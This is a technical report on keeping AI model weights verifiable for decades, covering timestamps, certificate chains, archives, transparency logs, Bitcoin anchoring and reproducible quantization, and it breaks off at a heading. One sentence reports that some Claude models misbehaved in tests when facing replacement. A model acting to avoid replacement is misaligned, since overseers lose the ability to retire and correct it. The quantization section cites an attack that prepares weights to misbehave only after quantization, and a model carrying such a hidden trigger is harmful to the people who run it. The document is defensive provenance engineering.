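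If the staff find no independent evidence, the new timestamp proves only which weights the archive held in 2043. They should record the gap openly, because a verifier who finds it unexplained in 2076 will have reason to suspect the rest of the archive's evidence.

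## Who vouches for the weights when the original signers are gone?

A complete evidence record proves that the example model's signature existed in December 2026, but not whose signature it was. By 2076, the developer, its certificate authority and the first timestamping authority may all have closed. The verifier then depends on records that someone collected while those organizations were still operating.

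### What a verifier needs besides the signature

The verifier starts with the developer's public key and follows the certificate chain up to a trust anchor. Every certificate in the chain must have been valid when the developer signed. The verifier also needs reason to accept the anchor and to believe that the name on the developer's certificate refers to the company that trained the model.

| What the verifier needs | Where it is in 2026 | How it disappears |
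|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | In the bundle, or on the authority's web server | The server shuts down with the authority |
| Revocation records | In the authority's published lists and on its live status server | The authority drops expired certificates from its lists, or closes |
| Trust anchor | In the lists that come with browsers and operating systems | Newer lists leave it out, and nobody keeps the old ones |
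| Proof that the key or anchor was the developer's | In company registers, the authority's identity checks and the developer's website | The company changes its name or closes, and someone else buys its web address |

The last item is most fragile when the developer signs with a bare key or runs its own certificate authority. The trust anchor is then the developer's own key, and often only the developer's website links that key to the developer.

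Revocation records may disappear within a few years. Under the usual internet standard, an authority has to provide them only until the certificate expires, according to ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service providers* (2025). The EU, however, requires authorities that issue "qualified" certificates, which come from audited and supervised providers, to provide a certificate's status even after it expires. But according to the BSI's *TR-03125 Preservation of Evidence of Cryptographically Signed Documents*, neither EU law nor ETSI's standards define precisely how long the live status server has to keep answering.

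An authority can also revoke certificates because it is closing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2530* (2025) requires a qualified authority to revoke all its remaining certificates before it closes, unless another provider takes over its duties. Suppose the developer's authority closes in 2027, a year before the developer's certificate would have expired. A verifier who has the timestamp T₁ can see that the signature came before the revocation. Without T₁, the verifier has to reject a genuine signature, even though nobody stole the key.

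Timestamping authorities have certificates too, so an archive needs the same records for T₁ and every later token. ETSI advises preservation services to use only timestamps whose revocation records give a reason, which lets a verifier tell an orderly closure from a stolen key.

### How archival signature formats collect the records

ETSI has standard signature formats that store this material with the signature. CAdES works for any kind of file and PAdES only for PDFs. Both have four levels, and in PAdES each level includes everything that the levels below it require, according to EVS (2024), Estonia's standards body. For the example model, the levels would work like this:

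1. At the basic level, the developer signs the manifest and includes its certificate.
2. At level T, a timestamping authority dates the signature to 14:30 on December 5, 2026.
3. At level LT (long-term), the developer or an archive adds the rest of the certificate chain and the revocation records.
4. At level LTA (long-term with archive timestamps), a new timestamp covers all of this, and the archive adds another whenever the latest one is about to fail.

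Under the EU's rules in *Qualified preservation services for electronic signatures and seals*, revocation information about the signer's certificate counts only if the authority issued it after the proven time of signing. A list published at noon on December 5 would therefore be useless, because a thief could have taken the key at one o'clock. The archive has to wait for the next list, and it might sensibly wait a few more days, since a company may not notice a theft at once.

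The archive timestamp at level LTA matters because certificate authorities also sign their revocation records. If an authority used RSA, a forger could from 2040 produce a record stating that a revoked certificate had been in good standing. An archive timestamp from December 2026 shows that the genuine record already existed.

In a PDF, the LT material goes into the file's Document Security Store. PAdES can't hold weights, but a developer could use it for a signed letter listing its release keys and the manifest's digest. CAdES suits the manifest. The OpenSSF bundle uses neither format, so the developer would have to make a separate CAdES signature, or an archive could put the certificates and revocation records into the evidence record as additional files. Level LTA does not replace hash-tree renewal, because it covers only the manifest, not the weights.

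### Preservation services

A developer can pay a preservation service to do this work. ETSI's policy standard, TS 119 511, sets the rules for such services, and ETSI's TS 119 512, *Protocols for trust service providers providing long-term data preservation services* (2023), defines how customers' software communicates with them.

If the customer doesn't supply the certificates and revocation records, the service must do its best to collect and check them. It must also announce in advance what it will do if it can't get them all. It may report a failure, keep what it has found, or try again later. A model developer should choose a service that reports failures, because a record that is missing in 2026 may be impossible to get by 2028.

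Ordinary archives often don't collect or check the data needed to validate signatures. ETSI notes that an archive without a preservation service does neither. A national library could therefore keep a model's 2 TB of weights intact for fifty years and still leave a verifier unable to check who signed them.

When a customer wants to change services, a service that stores data must supply an export-import package. The package contains the files, the evidence and all the information needed to check that evidence, so that another service can keep renewing it. But someone with authority has to request the package, and perhaps nobody will if the developer has closed. A service's closure plan must state what happens to the stored files, but ETSI doesn't require anyone to take them over.

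Customers can also delete their files, but to do so before the agreed period ends, they have to give a justification, which the service logs. A developer that regrets a release could use this right to destroy the best evidence of it, so it is safer if someone else also makes a deposit.

Germany's guideline for this kind of preservation is TR-03125, also called TR-ESOR. The BSI wrote it mainly for public authorities and describes it as a recommendation. It specifies software that sits between an organisation's applications and its archive. This software maintains the evidence, while the archive still stores the files. TR-ESOR's standard container embeds the files as text in an XML document, which would expand the example model from 2 TB to about 2.7 TB. Version 1.2.2 added a "logical" container, which only refers to files stored elsewhere and is far more practical for a model. That version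 also came with a free tool for testing evidence records.

### What EU law adds

Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, courts must presume that a qualified timestamp shows the right date and that data from a qualified archive is intact and has the stated origin, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Someone who disputes the date, integrity or origin of the weights must then produce evidence.

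The presumption about archived data covers only the time the archive has held it. If a qualified archive receives the example model in 2036, a court in 2076 will presume that nobody has altered it since 2036, but the presumption doesn't cover the ten years before that.

Qualified preservation services protect only qualified signatures and qualified seals (a seal is a company's equivalent of a signature), so they don't cover an ordinary model signature. Qualified archives, a separate category, accept any data, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2532* (2025) requires them to establish where the data came from. If an archive uses signatures or seals for this, they must be qualified, so it can't rely on the P-256 signature in an OpenSSF bundle to prove origin. It would need a qualified seal from the developer or other proof, such as a record that the developer itself delivered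 the files.

The law also lets archives change the electronic format of what they keep. This is sensible for old text documents, but converting a weight file would change its digest, so the developer's contract should forbid it.

The closure rules are stricter than ETSI's. A qualified provider must give its supervisor three months' notice of a planned closure and keep a closure plan that also covers bankruptcy. It must have enough money or insurance to carry out the plan, and must review the plan at least every two years. After closure, the provider's keys must be unusable for signing, and its records must remain accessible.

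These rules should help a verifier in 2076 a good deal, but one in 2526 much less, because the law requires providers to keep records accessible only for "as long as necessary" and depends on supervisors who may be gone by then. A presumption in court also won't help a historian, who will want to see the records themselves.

### What a successor's signature means

Suppose an archive takes over the example model in 2036. It checks the developer's signature, the certificates and all the digests, and then signs the result. The archive's signature is evidence that it found the developer's signature valid on that day, but not that it trained the model or knows who did.

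If the archive simply signed the manifest, a verifier in 2076 might mistake it for the developer. The archive should sign a written statement that includes:

- the manifest's digest under two hash functions;
- the developer's public key and the name on its certificate;
- the date of the check, the rules the archive applied and the result;
- where the archive got the weights, and when.

A timestamp doesn't replace this statement, because a timestamping authority never checks the signature it dates. If the revocation records later turn out to be incomplete, the verifier can still rely on the archive's statement that the signature was valid in 2036.

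A company that buys the developer is in a similar position. It may own the training records and employ some of the people who built the model, so its claims could be stronger evidence than an archive's. But it should still state what it checked and what it only inherited. A new signature alone would be no better evidence that the weights are the originals than if the developer had re-signed them, and a buyer that has inherited the developer's lawsuits has the same motive to substitute a safer version.

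### What one dishonest custodian can do

Over centuries, many custodians will hold the model. An archive might receive it from the developer in 2036 and pass it to a second archive in 2050, which passes it to a third in 2070. If the second archive is dishonest, the damage it can do depends on whether the evidence record has survived or only the custodians' signed statements have.

| What the dishonest archive tries | With the evidence record | With statements alone |
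|---|---|---|
| Altering the weights | Fails, because the old digests don't match | Works once it can forge the first archive's signature |
| Inventing a model and attributing it to the developer | Fails, because there is no genuine token from 2026 | Works once it can forge the first archive's signature |
| Destroying or withholding the weights | Works, unless someone else has a copy | Works, unless someone else has a copy |

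With the full record, a dishonest archive can destroy the proof but can't easily make it apply to other weights. It could let a renewal lapse, or hash the wrong files during a hash-tree renewal so that the genuine weights later fail the check. It could also suppress a 2027 notice that someone stole the developer's key in November 2026.

This protection depends on timestamps from outside the archive. ETSI allows preservation services to run their own timestamping authorities, and an archive that does so can backdate anything. A developer should insist on timestamps from at least one authority that the archive doesn't control.

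If only the statements survive, every custodian in the line has to be honest. Suppose each one serves for 25 years, so that 20 custodians cover the 500 years to 2526, and each has a 2% chance of substituting other weights. The chance that the original weights get through is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The honest custodians after a substitution don't help, because they will look after the false model just as carefully as the real one.

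### Three ways to hand over authority

**Threshold keys.** In 1979, Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key among several people so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and gives each holder a point on the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The holders get f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Any two points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the key. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line through that point. Real keys use much larger numbers, and replacing the line with a curve makes it possible to require more than two holders.

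When a holder leaves, the others can create new shares of the same key for a new group, and verifiers can keep using the same public key. But former holders who secretly kept their old shares can still rebuild the key together. With five holders and a complete change every 25 years, there would be 100 past and present holders by 2526. The method also works poorly with SLH-DSA, because the holders must either put the whole key together on one computer, where someone could copy it, or compute every hash jointly without revealing their shares, which is extremely slow.

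Nobody should inherit the developer's signing key. If an archive can sign with it in 2060, a verifier can no longer assume that a signature without an independent date came from the developer. It is better for the developer to destroy the key after signing and let successors sign under their own names.

**Root rotation.** The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for protecting software updates, and Sigstore uses it to distribute its own trust anchors. A root file lists the accepted keys and the number of signatures required. Each new version of the file must carry enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones. Software that has version 1 can then check version 2, use that to check version 3, and so on.

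For the example model, the 2026 root file might list five archives and require three signatures. If two archives close by 2050, the other three can sign a new version that lists two replacements. They can also move to a new signature scheme at the same time. If three archives close before anyone acts, no valid new version is possible.

TUF works best for software that updates regularly. A verifier who finds the 2026 root file in a vault in 2076 has a harder problem, because by then a forger may be able to compute the old keys and sign a false version 2. The archives therefore need to timestamp each root file when they publish it and renew those timestamps like the rest of the evidence.

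Several institutions can make parallel attestations, in which each gets a copy of the weights at release, checks the signature and signs its own statement. A verifier can then require, for example, that two out of three agree. If one institution closes, the others' statements are unaffected, and its replacement can check the original evidence for itself.

The institutions should also compare digests whenever a custodian changes, so that two honest ones can correct a dishonest third. For a substitution to succeed, two of the three would then have to substitute the same false weights in the same 25-year period. If each institution has the same 2% risk per period and their failures are independent, the chance of reaching 2526 without a successful substitution is about 98%, compared with 67% for a single line. Independence is doubtful, however, because institutions can share risks. Three archives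 in one country, for example, could all receive the same secret government order.

| | Threshold key | Root rotation | Parallel attestations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a successor receives | A share of one private key | A place on the list of accepted keys | A copy of the weights and evidence |
| Moving to a new signature scheme | Requires a new key and a new trust anchor | Part of the normal procedure | Each institution moves when it chooses |
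| If most members close | The key is lost | Nobody can issue a new list | The remaining statements still count |
| What the verifier must know | One public key | The first root file, and the dates of later ones | Several public keys and a rule for combining them |

For published weights, the best of these options is parallel attestations, each backed by an evidence record. They require storing three 2 TB copies, which is cheap, and no institution has to trust another's key. Root rotation is a useful addition because it lets verifiers learn which institutions have joined or left. Threshold keys add little, since a verifier can get the same protection by requiring three out of five separate signatures.

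### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from that date on. It will preserve them "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

Anthropic says it wants to avoid permanently ruling out any options and to be able to make old models available again. It cites users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. It also cites safety, because some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when facing replacement. Alongside the weights, it will keep a report on each retired model that includes an interview with the model. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was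 the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The commitment covers storage but makes no provision for signatures, digests, timestamps or outside custodians. If Anthropic brought Claude Opus 3 back in 2040, the public would have to take its word that these were the same weights. The company could fix much of this now, without releasing the weights, by having an outside authority timestamp a signed manifest for each model.

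The promise also ends when a successor would be needed. "At minimum" leaves room for Anthropic to do more, but it names no successor and makes no arrangement for bankruptcy or a sale. In a bankruptcy, the weights would probably be among the company's most valuable assets, and a buyer might have no duty to keep the old ones. EU law requires even a small timestamping company to have a closure plan and the money to carry it out. Anthropic calls its commitment a "small and low-cost first step". An obvious next step would be to deposit encrypted copies with two or three archives, along with the evidence and instructions for who gets the decryption keys if the company closes.

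## Can public logs and blockchains keep the evidence without a trusted signer?

Each timestamp in an evidence record carries an authority's signature, so an archive has to renew the timestamp before anyone can forge that signature. If many people keep copies of a published digest, the digest needs no signature, because a forger would have to alter every copy.

### A digest in the newspaper

Haber and Stornetta tried this in the early 1990s at Bellcore, an American telephone research company. In a message that May (1994) reposted in *coming soon*, Haber wrote that they had been printing the root of a hash tree in the Sunday New York Times every week for over two years. The notices ran among the public announcements near the end of the main news section. Bellcore then spun off a company, Surety, to sell the service.

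According to Surety's *Our Technology*, a customer sends Surety only a digest. Surety uses a hash tree to combine the digests that arrive together and links each root to the previous one, so each new value depends on every digest so far. The value printed each week therefore fixes all earlier records and their order.

Suppose the example model's digest had reached such a service on Saturday, December 5, 2026, and the newspaper had printed the week's value the next day. A verifier in 2076 would hash the model, follow the saved path of digests up to the weekly value, and compare that value with the one printed in a library's copy of the newspaper. The verifier could do this even if Surety no longer existed.

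Surety claims that nobody, including itself, can backdate a record. This is strictly true only once that week's newspaper is published. Until then, the company could still rearrange the week's records, although customers who already held receipts might notice.

The proof also needs a hash function that still resists second preimages, and surviving copies of the notice. Libraries around the world keep the Times, and Bayer and colleagues expected such notices to last indefinitely on microfilm. But the copies have to be independent. If every library threw out its microfilm and relied on one online archive, a forger would have to change only one database.

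### How a transparency log works

A transparency log publishes digests continuously instead of once a week. The operator hashes each new entry to make a leaf and adds it at the right-hand end of a hash tree. For a log with four leaves a, b, c and d, the root is

R₄ = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To show that c is in the log, the operator supplies d and H(a, b). This *inclusion proof* works like the inclusion path in an evidence record.

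At regular intervals, the operator signs the root together with the number of entries. The result is a *signed tree head*, which Sigstore calls a checkpoint. When leaves e and f arrive, the root becomes

R₆ = H(R₄, H(e, f))

A *consistency proof* shows that the old tree is still inside the new one. Here the proof is the single digest H(e, f). Anyone who kept R₄ can hash it together with H(e, f) and check that the result is R₆. If the operator had since altered b, the result would not match R₆.

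A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to its victims and the other to everyone else. Each tree would pass consistency checks. Independent *witnesses* guard against this split view. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and co-signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. If verifiers require signatures from four of five witnesses, any two groups of four share at least three members, so the operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses to get both trees signed.

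Sigsum, a log built around witnesses, is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the signer's key, the log and its key, and a few of the witnesses. But it uses Ed25519 signatures, so an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the signatures of all the witnesses, not just a few.

### Signing the example model through Rekor

If the developer signs the example model with Sigstore's default settings, the software creates a new key pair and gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. As Sigstore describes, the software then signs the manifest, discards the private key, and records the digest, signature and certificate in Sigstore's log, Rekor, which never receives the weights.

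A thief cannot steal a key that no longer exists, but verifiers depend on evidence that the developer signed within those ten minutes.

Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, 2026, describes how this went wrong. An Ed25519 verifier checks, in essence, whether

sB = R + hA

where B is a fixed point, A is the public key, (R, s) is the signature and h is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. With A equal to zero, the message drops out of the equation and one fixed signature is valid for every file. An attacker who stole a developer's login token once could get a certificate for this key and a timestamp for the fixed signature, then attach both to new files forever. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed it the same day. The attack worked because the timestamp covered the signature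 without the file. Bayer and colleagues had recommended timestamping both together in 1992.

Rekor's second version, whose first log opened in October 2025, no longer signs the time. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the signing software gets a timestamp from a separate authority. The log shows that an entry is public and where it comes in the sequence, but proving the exact time still depends on a trusted signer.

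### What a forger can do with the log's key

A forged signature normally has to appear in Rekor, where the developer can find it. But Hayden-IO points out in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* that a forger with Rekor's key and the witnesses' keys can sign a checkpoint for a tree that nobody else has seen and hide the forgery there.

A forger could also use the key to sabotage the log. Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* describes how someone could sign a false checkpoint that contradicts the real log. Verifiers could not tell which was genuine, so an honest operator would appear to have cheated and the log would become unusable.

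For the example model, the simplest defence is to save one of Rekor's December 2026 checkpoints in the evidence record. A verifier in 2076 can then compare roots directly, even if someone can forge the log's signature. Printing the root in a newspaper would have the same effect.

The log entry covers only the manifest, so the weights themselves still need hash-tree renewal before SHA-256 fails.

### When a log closes

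Sigstore plans to replace its logs regularly. Each Rekor v2 log has its own web address, and Sigstore will freeze each log soon after opening the next. Sigstore has promised a year's notice before it freezes the original Rekor. Sigstore's software gets the new addresses and public keys through The Update Framework.

A frozen log accepts no new entries, but its old proofs remain valid. Sigstore tells users to store each inclusion proof with the signed files, partly because Rekor v2 can't look up entries by digest. A verifier in 2076 who has the bundled proof and the old public key can check the example model without contacting the log.

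The rest of the log is also worth keeping because it is the only place to find out what else someone signed in the developer's name. Anyone may copy it, and Rekor v2 makes this easy by serving its tree as fixed blocks of data. A national library could store frozen logs much as it stores newspapers.

### Sigstore's post-quantum plans

In June 2025, Sigstore (2025) said it would adopt post-quantum schemes in its services once reliable implementations existed for Go, the language it mostly uses. Trail of Bits has since made the algorithms in Rekor and the certificate service configurable, but Sigstore's public service has no settled date for migrating.

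Hayden-IO proposes that Rekor v2 sign every checkpoint with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65. If an attack on elliptic-curve signatures became known, verifiers could then accept those signatures only up to a certain position in the log. This would preserve the example model's signature without the developer's help, but only if the attack became public before anyone used it. The proposal was still on Sigstore's to-do list in February 2026.

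In May, Conner (2026), in *Quantum Proofing Sigstore*, compared this approach with two ways of protecting certificates, using working demonstrations of all three.

| Design | What gains a post-quantum signature | Size of one bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | Nothing | 6.5 KB |
| Extra signatures on the log | Log entries and checkpoints | 16.9 KB |
| Hybrid certificates | Each certificate | 43.6 KB |
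| Merkle tree certificates | A whole batch of certificates at once | 15.1 KB |

The log signatures can be combined with either kind of certificate. None of the designs adds a post-quantum signature to the signed file. Conner calls the first design "PQC monitoring", because a forger could still make false certificates but could not hide them from the log. Bundle size matters for Sigstore because Sigstore also serves sites that distribute huge numbers of small software packages.

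Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency*, prepared for a 2026 conference, outlines a more thorough redesign in which a verifier needs little more than a signed checkpoint. An archive would have fewer signatures to preserve, but each proof would depend even more on the log's key.

Transparency.dev reports that Tessera, the software Rekor v2 runs on, already supports ML-DSA, and that its test witnesses co-sign with ML-DSA-44. But Sigstore decided in 2026 to keep the original Rekor as the default for the foreseeable future, because Rekor v2 and the post-quantum migration will both break older software and it wants to disrupt users only when necessary. A developer who signs with the default settings in December 2026 therefore wouldn't benefit from dual-signed checkpoints in Rekor v2, and should get separate post-quantum evidence now.

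### From the model's digest to a Bitcoin block

Bitcoin is a payment network with no central operator. About every ten minutes, a participant called a miner adds a block of transactions. Each block has an 80-byte header that contains the time, the root of a hash tree over the transactions, and the hash of the previous header. Miners vary a field in the header until the header's hash falls below a target, which takes an enormous number of attempts. Changing an old block means redoing this work for that block and all later ones.

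Todd, a Bitcoin developer, released OpenTimestamps in 2016 to date files this way for free. For the example model, the process would be:

1. The developer's software hashes the bundle, appends a random number and hashes the result again, so that the service does not learn the bundle's digest.
2. A public "calendar" server combines this value with others in a hash tree.
3. The server puts the root of a tree like this into a Bitcoin transaction.
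4. The transaction's hash leads through the block's own tree to the root in the header.

The finished proof is a list of instructions, such as "append these bytes" and "apply SHA-256". A verifier carries them out in order and checks that the result matches the root in the header. In Todd's example, the proof for a file containing "Hello World!" leads to block 358,391, from May 28, 2015, and the path inside the block has 11 digests.

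That path also passes through RIPEMD-160, a hash function with a 160-bit output, so finding a collision there would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts instead of 2¹²⁸. An archive should inspect the whole path, because the weakest function in it limits the strength of the proof.

It should also check that the proof is complete. At first, the proof contains only a reference to the calendar server, because the transaction takes hours to reach a block. If the developer never downloads the rest and the server closes, the link to Bitcoin is lost.

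Miners set the time in a Bitcoin block's header, within limits. Todd expects it to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly within a day. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), an Internet-Draft on how a log operator could anchor its entries in Bitcoin, treats the block's position in the chain as the proof and the clock time as a guide. Its opening example is an AI laboratory that has to show regulators when its model weights existed.

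### Which parts a quantum computer could forge

Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to authorize spending. A thief with a quantum computer could forge them and steal coins, but could not use them to put a new digest into a block from 2026. A verifier who follows the path doesn't check any signatures, because the timestamp depends only on SHA-256, which secures the path and the links between headers, and on the work that miners have added since.

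Widespread theft could indirectly endanger the chain by destroying Bitcoin's value. Miners would then have little reason to keep mining, and the chain would stop gaining protection.

The verifier also needs the right headers. All headers up to December 2026 take up about 80 MB, so an archive can keep them with the model. Fassbender requires verifiers to check the chain's work themselves rather than rely on a website's report of it. His published verification program does not yet meet this rule because it takes its headers from one website.

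### If Bitcoin stops or someone rewrites it

While miners are active, a forger in 2040 inserting a digest into a block from 2026 would have to redo 14 years of mining and overtake the other miners. Recent blocks are easier to reverse. DSHR (2025) cites 2024 research that puts the cost of acquiring most of Bitcoin's computing power at roughly $6.77 billion and finds that an attacker may not need a majority. Fassbender advises services to wait for six blocks, about an hour, before treating a timestamp as final, but an archive can easily wait a month.

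Suppose instead that Bitcoin stops in 2035. The total work in its chain stops growing while computers get cheaper. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the computing power that cost $6.77 billion in 2024 will cost about $100 in 2076. With a hundred times that computing power, a forger could redo nine years of mining at the 2024 rate in about a month. The forged chain could include an altered model in a block dated December 2026 and contain more work than the real chain. Computation may not keep getting cheaper this quickly for fifty years, but an archive should not depend on slower progress.

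After a shutdown, Bitcoin's history would therefore need independent copies of known age to protect it, as an old newspaper does. One dated copy of the last header would be enough, because the earlier headers can't be changed without changing it. The archive can prepare for a shutdown by adding a recent header to its evidence record at every renewal.

### Meng and Chen's renewal scheme

SHA-256 will eventually weaken too. Meng and Chen (2022), in *A Blockchain-based Long-term Time-Stamping Scheme*, prove that replacing the algorithms inside the blockchain is not enough. The customer must also replace the hash function applied to the data, for the same reason that an archive can't renew a timestamp forever without rehashing the data.

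One existing design renews a blockchain while its old hash function is weakening but still secure. The network divides all the blocks so far into sets, hashes each set with a new function, and stores the results in the headers of the next blocks. With sets of 1,000 blocks, Bitcoin could cover its whole history in about a week. Users also have to move to new signature keys before someone breaks the old signature scheme.

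For the customer's data, Meng and Chen offer three options:

| What the customer puts on the blockchain | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The data itself | There is no customer hash function to renew | Impractical for 2 TB, and it makes the data public |
| A new digest at each renewal | Works with free services such as OpenTimestamps | The customer has to keep every proof |
| A new digest together with the previous proof | The customer presents only the latest proof | The customer has to pay for a transaction, and the proofs grow |

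The second option suits the example model. In 2036, the archive would hash the weights with SHA3-512 and timestamp the new digest. Meng and Chen tested this kind of renewal on OpenTimestamps and a similar service, OriginStamp.

On Bitcoin as it works now, however, this would not protect the model against a severe break of SHA-256. The new digest would use SHA3-512, but the path above it would still use SHA-256, so an attacker might be able to attach a different digest to the same path. The customer cannot fix this alone, because Bitcoin's miners and developers would have to adopt the other half of the scheme. Instead of waiting for them, an archive can store the path and headers as files in an ordinary evidence record and renew them with a stronger hash function.

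Their security proof also assumes that verifiers know when each algorithm became unsafe and that a stronger one is always available in time. If someone secretly broke an algorithm, this scheme would fail, as an evidence record would.

### What has to survive

| | Print | Transparency log | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs besides the model | The path and several independent copies of the notice | The inclusion proof and a root of known age, or log and witness signatures that nobody could have forged | The complete path and the genuine chain of headers |
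| Precision of the date | About a week | Seconds, if the timestamping authority was honest | A few hours |
| If the operator stops | Old notices still work | Saved proofs still work | Old proofs work, but need dated copies of the headers |
| If SHA-256 loses second-preimage resistance | The proof fails unless someone renewed it in time | The same | The same |

These methods, like an authority's timestamp, don't show who made the model, so the developer should timestamp the weights together with the signature and certificate.

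A date also doesn't show that there was only one version. Todd describes someone who timestamps two conflicting records of a conversation and later reveals whichever is more useful. A developer could do this with two versions of a model, and nobody could tell from the digests in a newspaper or on Bitcoin. In Rekor, both entries would include the developer's certificate, so anyone with a copy of the whole log could find them. This is a strong reason to preserve the whole log as well as the model's inclusion proof.

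For a verifier in 2526, print is probably the best of the three. Libraries still hold many books from the 1520s, whereas Bitcoin dates from 2009 and Rekor from 2021. One printed page could hold a log's latest root, a recent Bitcoin header and the root of an archive's own hash tree, each with digests under two hash functions. The archive would need to print a new page, with new digests computed from the weights, before either function became unsafe.

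## What happens to the chain of custody when the weights are converted or kept secret?

A digest matches one exact sequence of bits, so a signature stops matching as soon as someone converts the weights. By 2050, someone may need to convert the example model because new software no longer loads its files, or because a library wants a smaller version it can afford to run. How much of the original proof still applies depends on whether and how the conversion changes the numbers.

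| Change | Effect on the weights | What a verifier can still match to the 2026 signature |
|---|---|---|
| New file format | Same numbers, arranged differently | Everything, after converting back |
| Fine-tuning | Further training changes some or all of the numbers | Unchanged layers, if the signer listed a digest for each layer |
| Quantization | Rounding to fewer bits changes nearly every number | Nothing, unless someone can repeat the conversion |

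The archive has to keep whatever a new format leaves out, such as the old file headers and the order of the tensors (the tables of numbers that make up each layer), so that the weights can be converted back. This information takes little space and lets anyone rebuild the 2026 files bit for bit.

For fine-tuned models, *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes signing a digest of each layer as well as one of the whole model. If fine-tuning changed 10 layers out of 100, a verifier could still confirm that the other 90 are the developer's. A manifest usually has one digest per file, so if one layer in a 20 GB file changes, the verifier can't confirm any of the file.

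CoSAI wants anyone who changes a model to sign the result, and describes a further signed claim that the result was "generated by following process P with inputs I". Such a claim shows who vouches for the conversion, but not whether the claim is true. For quantization, a verifier can sometimes check the claim by repeating the process.

### Can anyone repeat a conversion?

People who run models on their own computers mostly use quantized files, which often store about four bits per weight instead of 16. This would shrink the example model from 2 TB to about 0.6 TB. Usually the developer signs the original and someone else quantizes it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, consider a dishonest converter who starts from genuine weights but publishes something other than a faithful quantization of them. The converter's signature doesn't protect against this, because they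 can sign a tampered file too.

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of files on Hugging Face in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two contained no weights, and no publisher of the other 198 had disclosed everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the settings used to compile the conversion software. The source weights and any calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of the models. Only 19 model pages named the release of llama.cpp, the conversion program, and none named the compiler or the type of processor.

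These details matter because quantization is sensitive to tiny rounding differences. The program divides the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block and gives each weight a whole-number code, so that the scale times the code is close to the original weight. A weight of 0.131 gets the code 7 with a scale of 0.0200, but 6 with a scale of 0.0202. The program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit of a calculation can change which one it keeps.

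That last digit depends on how the compiler handles a × b + c. The processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or only once at the end. With rounding to three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 gives 0 if the product 1.2321 is first rounded to 1.23, but 0.0021 if only the final result is rounded. Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor. Under default settings, the results differed for three of the four quantization types they tried. When they turned off single rounding, all four matched. For the one model and type they tested, the change had no measurable effect on how well the model predicts text.

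They then tried to reproduce eight published files, two for each of four Qwen models.

| What they used | Files reproduced bit for bit |
|---|---|
| Only what the model's page disclosed | 1 of 8 |
| The publisher's choice of precision for each tensor, with the shortcut off, on x86 | 7 of 8 |
| The same on an Apple processor | 5 of 8 |

The model pages gave the general type of quantization but not which tensors the publisher had kept at higher precision. A rebuilder can recover that information from the header of the published file. The two files that matched only on x86 contained blocks of zeros, which the Apple processor stored with different codes for the same value. The eighth file was made with an older release of llama.cpp, whose build depended on the processor of the machine that compiled it. The best attempt to rebuild the file matched only 170 of its 339 tensors. The model came out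 in September 2024, so within two years the conversion could no longer be repeated.

Calibration data caused another failure. Many converters first run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, and store the measurements in a file called an importance matrix. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and the same software release. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. An archive therefore has to keep the matrix itself, because the text and the software are not enough to recreate it exactly.

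### A signed manifest of inputs

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest listing everything that went into the conversion: the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the software with its build settings, and parts other than weights, such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Independent rebuilders then repeat the conversion and report in a transparency log whether their result matches. Ordinary users can rely on these reports instead of repeating the conversion themselves.

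If every honest rebuild gives the same bits, a mismatch proves that the published file is not the one described in the manifest. Accepting near matches would be much weaker. Honest rebuilds with different rounding changed about 0.2% of the weights in one test, and Liu and Tsai found that a targeted alteration can stay within that normal variation. Checking a random sample is also weak against small changes. To have a 95% chance of detecting tampering, a verifier has to rebuild about 3% of the blocks if 100 were altered, but 95% of them if only one was.

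A match leaves several questions open:

- The converter may have chosen calibration data that harms the model. The manifest shows which data it used, but not whether the data was suitable.
- The source weights may be malicious. Liu and Tsai cite a 2025 attack that prepares full-precision weights to misbehave only after quantization. An honest conversion of such weights passes the check.
- The converter's source may not be the developer's signed release. Converters usually change the developer's files to a 16-bit GGUF file first, and rebuilders have to check that step too. Liu and Tsai did so for one model and got an exact match.
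- Some quantization methods run on graphics processors and may not give repeatable results. A verifier would then have to rely on a secure chip that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

The proposal also depends on someone in 2076 being able to run the software, which is a weakness for an archive. The archive should keep the source code, the compiler and a description of the processor's arithmetic, so that a later computer can imitate the old one exactly. Together these take up very little space compared with the weights.

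### Converting the example model in 2050

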